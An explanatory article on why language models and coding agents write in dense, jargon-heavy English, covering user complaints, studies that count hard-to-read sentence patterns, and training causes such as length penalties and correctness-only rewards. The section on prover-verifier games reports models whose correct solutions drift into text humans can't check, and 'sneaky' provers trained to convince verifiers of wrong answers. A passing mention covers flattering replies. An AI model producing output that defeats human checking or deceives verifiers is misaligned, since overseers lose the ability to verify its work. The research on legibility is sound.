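# Why AI models write in dense technical jargon, and the attempts to make them write plainly

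## What users find hard to read

Since about spring 2026, many users have complained that language models write terse, jargon-heavy English that is hard to follow. They complain about both chat models, which answer questions, and coding agents, which work on software by themselves, reading files, running commands and editing code. Most of the complaints concern Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, and its coding agent Claude Code, but users also complain about other companies' models.

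On 22 June 2026, Werner Robitza, who works with Claude Code all day, gave an example on his blog, slhck.info. Claude had written a line that began "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". Robitza commented, "I'm sorry, what?"

To cap something is to put an upper limit on it. A handler is code that runs when a certain event happens, and a lifecycle is the series of stages a thing passes through, such as created, running and finished. So the study-lifecycle handlers are probably the code that runs when a study starts, changes or ends. Programmers say that a program hangs when it stops responding without shutting down, and that it wedges another program when it leaves that program stuck. A deep link opens a particular page inside an app instead of the app's front page.

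A likely plain version is: "Set a time limit on the code that runs when a study starts or ends. Then a study that stops responding can no longer keep its page from opening." The time limit is a guess, because "cap" comes with no quantity. Claude may just as well have meant a limit on how many handlers run at once, or on how often they try again. An outsider also can't tell what a study is in this software (it could be a clinical trial, a survey or a set of medical scans) or which link "the deep-link" is. Any programmer can look up "handler" and "wedge", but understanding the rest requires knowing the project, and the choice of limit depends on what the agent found out during the task. Robitza presumably knew the project and still had trouble with the sentence.

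### How a coding agent gets to its final message

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why the study page never loads. The agent begins with a tool call, an action it takes through software, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then rereads that text and writes the next tool call. In *Write for people* (Normcore Tech, 2026), Vicki Boykis describes this arrangement as just a model working in a loop with external tools. The loop can run for many rounds before the agent stops and writes the user a final message about what it found and changed. A user who was doing something else in the meantime has to rely on that message alone to learn what happened.

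Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers charge by the token, so a long answer costs more than a short one. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. During a task, it holds the request, the tool calls and their results, and any notes the agent has made. The user may not have all of this in mind. When Claude wrote "the deep-link", the file that defines the link may well have been in its context window, but the user may not have opened that file for months.

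The context window also holds the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat models, and the programmer Simon Willison has arranged them so readers can see what changed from one model to the next.

A model first learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and works. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In verifiable-reward training (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by running code the model wrote, and the model earns a reward if the answer passes. The linguists Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) point out in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that rewarding correct answers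 does not necessarily reward clarity.

### Five faults under one complaint

People who call this writing unreadable are describing at least five faults. These often appear in the same message, but they need different fixes.

Abbreviations and fragments are the easiest problems to spot. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* quotes comments from a thread on r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit forum for users of Claude. One commenter had a term "initialVerification" in an app, and Claude started writing "IV" everywhere. "Intravenous? Roman 4?" the user asked. Fragments leave out the small words that connect the parts of a thought. Robitza calls them "highly compressed half-sentences".

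An ordinary English word, spelled out in full, can still tell the reader nothing when it is used as an undefined label. Robitza describes how, when someone corrects a report and asks Claude for a second version, Claude tends to mark findings as "Revised", "Replaced" or "Retracted", and to write headings saying that the cause and the lever "Were Misstated". These labels describe changes to the document, so a reader who never saw the first version can't tell which cause is meant or what was retracted, and learns little about the report's subject.

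Stacked nouns come from the normal English habit of putting one noun in front of another, as in "coffee shop". Clark and colleagues count three or more nouns in a row as a stack. One of their examples, "horror movie soundtrack generator" from Claude Sonnet 5, is easy to read because the nouns are familiar. When they are unfamiliar, the reader has to guess the missing prepositions and verbs. Robitza got an answer from Claude that began "This is a real fleet-storm collapse", which sounds like a disaster. Judging by the sentences that followed, "collapse" apparently meant "merge", and Claude was proposing an improvement to the software so that it would report one incident, instead of a storm of separate ones, when most of a monitored fleet gets worse at the same moment.

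Users joke mostly about metaphors used in place of literal statements. The Reddit users collected "load-bearing" for anything important, "blast radius" for how much a change could break, and "clique" where Claude could have written "group". Clark and colleagues cite a model that wrote of patterns "where this asymmetry bites". The reader learns that something goes wrong but has to work out what. A minority in the Reddit thread defended some of the vocabulary, with reason. "Footgun", for a feature that makes it easy to hurt yourself, is older than any of these models, and it is quicker than the explanation for engineers who know the word, though anyone else has to work out what it means.

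When a text gives details without a main point, the problem is harder to identify because each sentence may be perfectly clear. In *Asides on AI prose quality*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, one participant complained that AI text "overemphasises details and underemphasises the central ideas". With coding agents, this user had to skim over fluff and then ask about the substance, which the agent had squeezed "into one obtuse word". The report Robitza found has the same problem, since it opens with a table headed "What Changed in v3" before explaining what the report is about.

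Spelling out "IV" or replacing "wedge" with "block" takes a second. A list of forbidden words can't fix a message with no main point, because someone has to decide what matters in it and reorder it.

Robitza treats stock phrases, such as "Honest caveat" or "It's not X, it's Y", as a first, milder level of the problem. They irritate people and give away that a machine wrote the text, but anyone can understand them. The distinction matters because many of the complaints, and most of the jokes, are about phrases of this kind.

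### Length and density

Users complain that AI text is too long, and also that it is too compressed. Both complaints can be true of the same text. Information density is how much meaning a text carries per word, whether or not a reader can follow it. Take two invented reports of one repair:

- "I've taken a careful look at the login page you mentioned, and I'm very happy to be able to tell you that it is now working again."
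- "Login fixed: stale-session retry loop gated on refresh, 401 burst collapsed."

The first version has 27 words and one fact, that the login page works. The second has fewer than half as many words and at least three further facts: the page kept retrying with an expired session, it now waits for a new session before trying again, and a burst of "not authorised" (401) errors now shows up as one. The first is quick to read but teaches the reader little. The second takes longer, and many people still don't understand it. A final message of forty lines in the second style would be both long and dense, and asking the agent to be brief would remove some of the lines without making the others any easier to read.

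In the Julia thread, one participant had a language model summarise another's complaint in one sentence, which began by calling AI prose "dense and meandering at once". The person who had complained replied that the summary was unfaithful, because it turned a complaint about badly organised information, with no ranking of what mattered, into a remark about length.

Density is not a fault in itself, either. Boykis gives "Bumped dependencies" as an example of a good description of a change. Every programmer knows from those two words of jargon that someone has updated the outside packages a program relies on. Her bad example begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices", and its extra words add nothing the reader needs. The outsider in Robitza's case, however, did need a few more words about the study, the limit and the link.

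### From wordy chatbots to "Claudish"

People used to complain that chatbots talked too much. Park and colleagues (2024), quoted by mcp.directory, wrote that training on human feedback exploits a bias towards verbosity, with people often rating an eloquent, well-formatted answer highly even when it helps them less. In July 2025 the running joke was about chatbots' flattery. Jadhav's *Claudialect* (2026) retells the bug report that made the joke famous, in which Claude Code asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code replied "You're absolutely right!"

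In July 2026, Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media still described the output of coding agents as "usually verbose". He is quoted in *AI's costs are going through the roof*, and his story was about companies that make their agents talk like cavemen to save on tokens. By then users were also complaining about word choice. On 26 April 2026, one filed a bug report about "load-bearing", a word that had become much more frequent with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. A thread on how to stop it drew 229 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Jadhav considers the rise in the word's use beyond doubt, but warns that the figure people cite for it comes from one user's count.

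Robitza's post followed in June, and the Reddit thread appeared on 6 July. Its author wrote that Claude "invents concepts without defining them and bakes them into specs and plans". Colleagues return to specs and plans weeks later, so an undefined term does more damage there than in a chat. The post drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments in its first day. One commenter had blamed the trouble on "bad brain fog" before suspecting the model. In August Boykis, who could still read the code, reported being unable to understand the titles and descriptions of pull requests, in which programmers propose and explain changes to shared code.

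mcp.directory treats the size of the Reddit thread as proof of a shared complaint, and that much is fair. How common the fault is, no thread can tell. People who have no trouble with Claude's messages have little reason to open a discussion about them, nobody knows how many users saw the post and scrolled on, and an upvote may come from someone who understands "footgun" perfectly well and is sick of it.

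Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, explained publicly on 23 September why the company's models had written worse after Opus 4.6, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (IT之家, 2026). This is one person's judgement, but it carries more weight because it comes from inside Anthropic. Kernion was more satisfied with the writing of the new Opus 5.5 than with that of any other model since Opus 4.6, but called the problem hard and said Anthropic would keep working on it.

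By this time the style was called "Claudish". Robitza tentatively ("I think") credited the name to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Blockchain.News' *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (2026) summarises a post of 10 June 2026 in which Mollick used the word for jargon that grew denser as several agents worked together on a long task. No earlier dated use is known, so Mollick is the best candidate, but the word is easy to invent and several people may have done so. In University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for the style, says only that "people have nicknamed" it and names no inventor.

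The word's meaning has also shifted. Deng applies it to the compact technical English of Claude Code "and other coding agents". *Nace el 'dialecto Claudés'* (2026), a Spanish news story published by Qué! in early September, uses "claudés" for the jargon that programmers themselves pick up after a day of talking to Claude Code. Deng's sense is the one that matters for readers of AI text, and it rightly includes the writing of other agents.

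Still, several users find OpenAI's models clearer. The Reddit poster wanted Claude to "speak plainly", as OpenAI's coding agent Codex seemed to do without special instructions. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) thought that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 wrote more "normally", but that the Chinese model Kimi K3 sounded like Claude, which cmart attributed to training on Claude's output. These are impressions, formed on different tasks and with different instructions. In October 2026, Clark and colleagues found many anecdotes about unintelligible AI text but very little academic work on it. They measured nine recent models from four developers, including OpenAI, and found that all nine used some hard-to-process constructions more often than human writers do.

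## Which sentence patterns make the text hard, and how often models use them

Some sentences take longer to read than others that mean the same thing. Psychologists have long explained this in two ways, which a newer theory combines, according to MIT News. Readers slow down when they can't predict the next word, and when they have to connect a word with one much earlier in the sentence. In "the doctor who the lawyer distrusted annoyed the patient", for example, they have to connect "annoyed" with "doctor", five words back.

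Clark and colleagues picked six sentence patterns that earlier experiments had linked to one or both of these difficulties, and counted how often 14 language models use them. The evidence is much stronger for some of the six than for others.

### Six patterns and why they are hard

Clark and colleagues measure rare word pairs by counting the pairs of neighbouring words in a model's reply that never occur in a large body of human text. In a coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". The odd pair is presumably "verified red". Testing tools show failures in red, so Opus 5 probably meant that it had run each new test on the old code and seen it fail. Both words are common, but hardly anyone has seen them together, so the first doesn't help readers guess the second.

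The team also measures how predictable each word is. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is its probability given the words before it. A word with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance has about 10. In reading experiments, the time people spend on a word grows in step with its surprisal. The team estimates p with a trigram model, which is essentially a table of how often each word follows the two before it. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so a perplexity of 200 means the next word is, on average, as hard to guess as a pick from 200 equally likely words.

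A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb, and its length is the number of words from one to the other. In a chat about learning an instrument, Claude Sonnet 5 began a sentence "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you". The verb "teaches" comes nine words after its subject, "guitar", so the reader has to keep the guitar in mind until then. Long sentences can contain longer links, so the researchers adjust for sentence length. They also exclude sentences of more than 30 words, which may leave out some of the hardest to read.

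In "the house that the contractors built", the words after "house" are called an object relative clause because the house is the object of "built". People read it more slowly than "the contractors that built the house", probably because the word order is unusual and the first noun is further from the verb. Dropping "that" gives "the house the contractors built", which is one word shorter but puts two noun phrases side by side with nothing to mark the start of the clause. Common wording makes these clauses easier, and few people will stumble over "leave the job you hate", one of the team's examples from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

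Stacked nouns make the reader work out which words go together. Clark and colleagues cite an old newspaper headline, "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which can mean that the squad helps someone a dog has bitten or that it helps a dog bite someone. There are two ways to group three nouns, five ways to group four, and fourteen ways to group five. Claude Fable 5 suggested that schools could give volunteers a "community service honor cord". An American who has seen graduates wearing coloured cords will group those four nouns at once, but other readers may have to reread them.

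Verbs made from nouns can confuse readers when the writer makes them up on the spot. Fable 5, for example, told a chat user to "calendar it". Because "calendar" is nearly always a noun, a reader first takes it for one, then has to reread it as a verb and guess that it means putting something in a calendar. Familiar verbs of this kind, such as "bottle" in "bottle whiskey", are often perfectly ordinary.

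The last pattern joins an inanimate subject to a verb that normally needs a living one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item". In a coding example, the function is_file() "swallows that and returns False", meaning that it continues after an error without reporting it. Readers use their knowledge of what is alive to work out who did what to whom. When a thing appears in a person's role, they may have to reanalyse the sentence. In some laboratory studies, such mismatches produced a brain response that researchers associate with reanalysis.

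Most of the six patterns save words. For example, "bites" is shorter than "causes an issue". Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that training models to be brief is partly responsible, and they test this in a separate experiment.

The line that Robitza couldn't understand, "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link", contains at least three of the six patterns. "Cap" and "wedge" are verbs made from nouns, "study-lifecycle handlers" is a stack of nouns, and a study can't literally wedge anything. The line very likely contains some rare pairs too. Counting sentence patterns can't detect an undefined label, such as "study" here, or a missing main point, so this experiment mostly doesn't measure those two faults.

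### 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays

Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier in September 2026: four Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The other five, all small open models, were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. For both families, the team included the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the Instruct model, which has also learned to answer requests. The third Olmo version, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

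Each of twelve models had one chat on each of ten topics, such as renting or buying a home, getting a first dog, and learning the guitar at 40. Every model got the same opening message, and then an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user, prompted to write casually, push back now and then, and never say goodbye. A chat stopped after 12 replies or 20,000 tokens, and 113 of the 120 chats reached 12 replies. The test excluded the base models because they can't hold a conversation.

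In the 45 coding sessions, each of the nine recent models worked on five public Python software projects. The simulated user, playing an owner who knows the project but not every part of its code, asked the model to find and fix bugs, then sent up to ten more messages asking about the results. Clark and colleagues analysed only the final message of each turn, after removing blocks of code and replacing each file name or code identifier with a placeholder. Their counts therefore cover only the English that the user has to read.

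Each of the 14 models also wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total. The team compared these with 2,934 essays that American students in grades 6 to 12 had written on the same assignments, keeping only those with a score of 5 or 6 out of 6. It compared the chats with film and television subtitles, and the coding sessions with text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

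Every model that can chat ran in the same open-source agent program, Pi, and the coding agents all received the same short system prompt. That makes the models comparable, but people who complain about Claude Code are reading replies from a model that has Anthropic's own instructions in its context window. The simulated owner of the software was also told to ask for explanations "in plain terms". Some of the coding replies therefore answer a request for plain English, so the counts may understate how dense a message is when nobody has asked for that.

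### Into Japanese and back

A difference between model and human text may come from the subject rather than the style. A reply about savings will mention "money market funds" whoever writes it, which raises the count of stacked nouns. Clark and colleagues made a second comparison by translating the models' own text, which kept the subject the same and changed only the wording.

They use NLLB-200, a translation model, to translate each sentence of a reply separately into Japanese and back into English. They then count the six patterns in the resulting English and compare the counts with those for the original. As an invented example, "The retry loop swallows the error" might come back as "The retry loop ignores the error", which has the same content without the word "swallows".

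Translation models favour common wording. If a pattern disappears when a text is translated into another language and back, the content evidently did not need it, and the language model had chosen a harder wording over an easier one. If a phrase such as "money market funds" comes back unchanged, it is simply the usual name.

The choice of Japanese is debatable. The team relied on *Multilingual Whispers* (Federmann, Elachqar and Quirk, 2019), which found that translating through languages unrelated to English yields more varied paraphrases. But the paper also found that related languages are a more robust source of paraphrases. More varied paraphrases can drift further from the original meaning, and the comparison depends on the meaning staying the same.

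### What the models overuse

The two comparisons differ in what they cover, and their results agree more closely for some patterns than for others. The table gives the results for the nine recent models.

| Pattern | Compared with human writers | Compared with the same text after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | More in all nine (essays only) | More in almost all, in chats, coding and essays |
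| Inanimate subjects with verbs for living things | More in all nine (essays only) | Largely the same result |
| Verbs made from nouns | No general excess among the team's findings (essays only) | Largely the same result |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | More in most models, in conversation | Largely the same result |
| Stacked nouns | More in most models, in conversation | More in chats and coding, little difference in essays |
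| Long dependencies | Longer in most models, in conversation | Longer in chats and coding, equal or slightly shorter in essays |

By contrast, the models' text had fewer object relative clauses with "that" than the round-trip versions did, which fits a habit of leaving out optional words.

Clark and colleagues write that all nine models use more rare pairs and more inanimate subjects than people do, but the human comparison covers only essays by American schoolchildren, which is a serious restriction. For chats and coding sessions, the team used subtitles and Stack Exchange posts to decide which pairs are rare, so those texts can't also provide the human score. The team also didn't run its two verb counts on them. In the essays, it left the students' spelling mistakes in, which ra,ises their count of rare pairs because a misspelt word makes a pair that no reference text contains. The models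 still exceeded that count. However, a good adult essayist would probably also use rarer pairs than a fourteen-year-old, so a higher count isn't necessarily a fault.

The differences between the original and round-trip versions were smaller in the essays than in the chats and coding sessions. Clark and colleagues speculate that some patterns build up over a long exchange, where a model has more to compress, whereas an essay answers a single request. The difference could also arise because school essays follow a formula that every model has seen thousands of times. Comparing the first reply of each chat with the twelfth would help separate the two explanations.

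Recent models from all four developers overuse rare pairs and inanimate subjects, so the habit isn't peculiar to Claude, despite the nickname "Claudish". The clearest divide is between the recent models and most of the small open ones. Text from both Llama models, Olmo base and Olmo Instruct changed least in translation and was closest to the student essays in its rare pairs and verbs. Olmo Think has seven billion parameters, the same as the other two Olmo models, but its text changed as much as the frontier models' text did, so a model evidently doesn't have to be large to write this way.

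Within the Olmo family, the differences grow from base to Instruct to Think. The models weren't made in that order, so this doesn't show that the English gets harder at every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Instruct and Think as separate branches. Instruct starts from an early version of Think and then gets its own training, and both branches finish with verifiable-reward training. The developers tuned Instruct, whose English changed less in translation than Think's, for short answers. The comparison also has a small flaw, because a technical fault gave Olmo Think a different system prompt from the other models in the chats and essays.

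The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, is cleaner because both come from the same developer and did the same tasks, two to three weeks apart. Opus 5.5 scored lower on the hard patterns in 19 of 21 comparisons. In eight of these, the two models' 95% intervals didn't overlap. A 95% interval is the range in which a score would probably fall if the team repeated the work with other conversations. If each comparison were a separate coin toss, Opus 5.5 would win 19 or more of the 21 about once in 9,000 tries. The comparisons aren't separate, since one odd phrase can raise both the count of rare pairs and the perplexity, so the true odds are less extreme. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, and the result agrees with the view of Anthropic's Jackson Kernion that Opus 5.5 writes better than the models just before it.

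Opus 5 also wrote a lot. A coding session ended early if its final messages added up to an estimated 8,000 tokens. Three of the 45 sessions ended this way, and all three were with Opus 5. Users who call the text both too long and too compressed may well be right about this model.

### What translation does to any text

The round trip removes some unusual wording from any text, which makes it a weaker test. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained several translation systems on European Parliament speeches, which people had given or translated long before chatbots existed. They then had the systems translate the same text they had learned from, which is the easiest task for them. In the original English, 12.1% of the words were outside the 2,000 most common. In the best system's English, the share was 10.7%, so about one in eight or nine of the rarer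 words had gone. A round trip translates the text twice, so it may remove more.

A drop in rare pairs after the round trip therefore reflects both the model's tendency toward odd wording and the translator's tendency toward common wording. The direct way to separate the two is to put human text through the same round trip. If student essays lost half as many rare pairs as Claude's essays, the translator would probably account for half of Claude's loss. Clark and colleagues had 2,934 student essays but describe no round trip of human text.

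The small open models partly make up for this. Their essays went through the same translator, and the use of rare pairs changed little or not at all for the Llama models and Olmo base. These essays were also the closest to the students' in rare pairs and verbs, so they are a reasonable stand-in for human essays. If NLLB-200 heavily flattened every text, it should have flattened these too, so the translator is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Llama and Claude.

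The comparison models provide little or no control where one would be most useful. The two base models wrote only essays, which are also where translation changed the recent models' text least. In the chats, the only controls are Llama Instruct and Olmo Instruct. The coding sessions have no control because only the nine recent models took part, yet most of the complaints are about coding agents. A translator trained on general text might well simplify a human programmer's "idempotent" as readily as Claude's.

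Translation also removes more from some texts than from others. Plain writing has little to lose. A newspaper columnist with a gift for fresh metaphors would probably lose as much as Claude does, and readers would miss what was lost. A large drop shows that the wording was unusual, but not whether it was bad.

Translating through Japanese may also change sentences for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Japanese writers use inanimate subjects with verbs like "ask" much less freely than English writers do, so a sentence about a song that asks for something may be reworded. Japanese relative clauses also have no word for "that", so some of the missing "thats" may just result from how NLLB-200 translates back into English. Russian does have such a word, and Clark and colleagues repeated the procedure through Russian and with a second translation model. However, they report only the length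 of the replies from the repeat, which doesn't show whether translation caused these changes.

The team marks many of the differences as statistically significant without correcting for the number of tests. Eight measures across 35 combinations of model and task make about 280 tests, and roughly 14 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. One such result for a single model is therefore weak evidence. The results for rare pairs are more reliable because they go in the same direction in nearly every recent model and all three kinds of text.

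The evidence on inanimate subjects and rare pairs is good, because the comparison with the students and the comparison with the round trip have different weaknesses but lead to the same answer. The evidence on long dependencies and stacked nouns comes from the comparison with conversation, where the human text for the chats is film dialogue, a loose match. Film characters speak in short lines about things the audience can see and rarely explain subjects like mortgages. Almost anyone writing careful advice would use more stacked nouns than a film script does. Stack Exchange is a closer match for the coding sessions, though its users write for strangers, while an agent reports to the software's owner.

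### Counting patterns is not measuring readers

Clark and colleagues did not test any readers in this experiment. They counted patterns that had slowed readers in other studies, usually in sentences written for those studies, and assumed that the same patterns slow people reading a model's replies. That is likely on average, but many of the team's own examples are easy to read. GLM-5 wrote in an essay that a process "mirrors real-world challenges", and "mirrors" counts as a verb made from a noun, just as "calendar it" does. Terra's phrase "time away from activities they care about" contains an object relative clause without "that", and adding "that" would make it worse.

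Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, also tested no readers, but they estimated reading time. They trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how many milliseconds a reader will spend on each word. They then asked GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine recent models, to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words without leaving out any facts. It refused four. For the other 496 articles, the predicted time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds. But the rewrites were shorter, averaging 496 words instead of 511, so the predicted time for a whole article fell slightly, from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds.

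These are tiny changes. On text it wasn't trained on, the prediction model was off by about 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, several times the difference between Terra and the journalists. Averaging over 496 articles removes much of the random error, but not an error that affects all AI text alike. Such an error is possible because the eye-movement recordings came from people reading newspaper articles, encyclopedia entries and an Agatha Christie novel.

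Terra's words were longer and less common than the journalists', which slows readers, but they were also easier to predict from the text before them, which helps. Average surprisal was 6.5% lower. Clark and colleagues found that Terra and the other recent models write less predictable English. The results may differ partly because Clark and colleagues judge each word by the two before it, whereas Cekini and colleagues use a small language model that takes in more of the preceding text. A rare word can be quite predictable once the reader knows what the article is about. The tasks also differed. Terra was rewriting an article that a journalist had already organised for the public, under an instruction to "write naturally", which is a very different task from reporting on a bug it had just fixed.

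In the news study, the more Terra shortened an article, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise (the correlation was −0.46). Terra also tended to replace the words it cut with longer and rarer ones. A shorter text therefore doesn't take proportionately less time to read.

Longer sentences can also be easier to process. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times stories from the headline and the first three words. Models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote sentences of about 22 to 29 tokens, compared with 18 to 20 for models from 2023. Yet the newer text scored as easier to process when a computer program analysed its grammar. That score may not match what human readers find difficult, and all of these models are older than the complaints. Still, newer models don't necessarily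 write more tangled sentences, at least in news.

### The noun-heavy style of 2024

Linguists had found a distinctive style in AI text before anyone called it Claudish. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) used thousands of human texts from six genres, including news, fiction, academic writing and speech. The researchers gave models roughly the first 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the models' continuations with the human originals on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

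GPT-4o used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at about twice the human rate. It used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at more than five times the human rate. The models trained to follow instructions wrote in this dense, noun-heavy way even when continuing a conversation. The Llama 3 base models stayed much closer to human rates. Since the base and Instruct versions of Llama share their initial training, Reinhart and colleagues concluded that the later training caused most of the difference.

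Later findings on nouns are mixed. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had 14% more nouns than essays people wrote by themselves, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns. But *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports more compounds in scientific texts written by people than in versions that models had reworked. Scientists routinely stack nouns, so a model that rewrites their texts may well break up some of the stacks. Whether a model adds or removes nouns seems to depend a good deal on the human writing it is compared with.

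The Llama Instruct models also show that the older style differs from the newer one. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 Instruct was far from human writing in its use of nominalizations and participles, but Llama 3.1 Instruct hardly changed in the Japanese round trip two years later. The models of 2024 used familiar constructions too often, and people complained mainly that they went on too long. In one sentence that Reinhart and colleagues quote, Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote that certain schemes can "reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution". The sentence is heavy with nouns and rather dull, but easy to understand.

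## How rewards for correct and short answers can compress language

Training could make a model's English dense by favoring shorter text. A developer may use a length penalty, which slightly reduces the model's reward for each token it writes. Long texts may also fail more often because they fill the context window before the work is finished. Either way, the model could learn wordings that carry the same content in fewer tokens, whether or not people can follow them.

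In the drift account, nothing favours dense wording. A program that checks answers gives the same reward to a clear solution and a baffling one, as long as both are right, so the model's style can drift.

If the compression account is right, text should be short for what it contains and should leave out optional words such as "that". Under the drift account, text can be odd in any way, and may well be long. Clark and colleagues draw on both accounts. They tested whether a length penalty changes a model's grammar, and they speculate that replacing human raters with automatic checks removed a pressure to be understood.

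### Human feedback favoured longer answers

In RLHF, a chatbot learns to get high scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people rank answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models this way on three sets of preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens when the preferences were human rankings of answers to general questions. It grew from 203 to 257 on technical questions, where upvotes on Stack Exchange stood in for rankings, and from 59 to 94 in conversations, where a language model had written both the preferred and the rejected replies.

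The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On the general questions, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer answers. The remaining share was 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions.

They also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On the general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. Such judges may be biased towards long answers, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the judges preferred these only 48% of the time, even though they were longer than the answers from the model trained on length.

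Human feedback favours longer answers, so Clark and colleagues think the pressure to compress language more plausibly comes from training that rewards verifiably correct answers. This explanation is incomplete, because rewarding correct answers can also make text longer.

### Rewarding correctness alone

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

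The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions from before the training, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model. They made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check is most useful.

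Some of those errors may be due to length, since 45 seconds is little time to read a solution that works the problem out three times. But the test used human readers, unlike most of the evidence on AI prose. The result supports the drift account and counts against the idea that rewarding correctness alone makes text terse, because these solutions became long and hard to read.

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model's accuracy dropped sharply after about 8,000 training steps because its solutions were reaching the maximum length. A solution that is cut off before the answer gets no reward, so a length limit can act as a hidden length penalty. Much the same applies to an agent that fills its context window halfway through a task. However, the researchers observed only the drop in accuracy and don't describe the model recovering by writing more densely.

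The French company Mistral describes a different kind of drift in *Magistral* (2025). In early experiments with reinforcement learning on maths and code, its model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but users wouldn't have wanted it. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added a small bonus, 0.1, for keeping to one language. This stopped nearly all the mixing, and the model reasoned as well as before. Checking whether a stranger would understand a text is much harder to automate than identifying its language, which a classifier can do easily.

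Kirchner and colleagues tried to make the reward depend on a reader, a second and much weaker model called the verifier. Its initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the stronger model, the prover. The verifier first learns to predict which solutions are correct. The prover then earns rewards for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct when it plays a "helpful" role and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, and the process repeats.

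After several rounds of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as solutions from before the training. But the model's accuracy had improved only about half as much as when it was trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. When they used a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, though they can't rule out that badly chosen settings were the cause. If that result holds, asking a frontier model whether prose like its own is clear may be a poor test.

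*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided the tax by training two models. One learns only to solve the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that a weaker model can check it, without changing the answer. With a small Llama model, accuracy was 57.0% before the rewriting and 56.9% after. A model that Kim and Lee trained with roughly the earlier method reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. They noticed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and better structured, but they did not test them on human readers.

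### Length penalties in published recipes

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, also saw responses grow much longer during reinforcement learning. The longer reasoning improved the answers but cost more, and the team notes that people often dislike such "overthinking". As *Kimi k1.5* (2025), its report on an early reasoning model, explains, the team therefore added a reward for being short. The model writes several responses to each problem, and each correct response gets

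length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Three correct responses of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens would get length scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong response gets the same deductions for length but never a bonus for being short. The team multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. Because the shortest and longest responses in each group set the scale, two correct responses of 10 and 11 tokens would also get 0.5 and −0.5. The length includes both the reasoning and the final answer, so an extra token in either lowers the score by the same amount.

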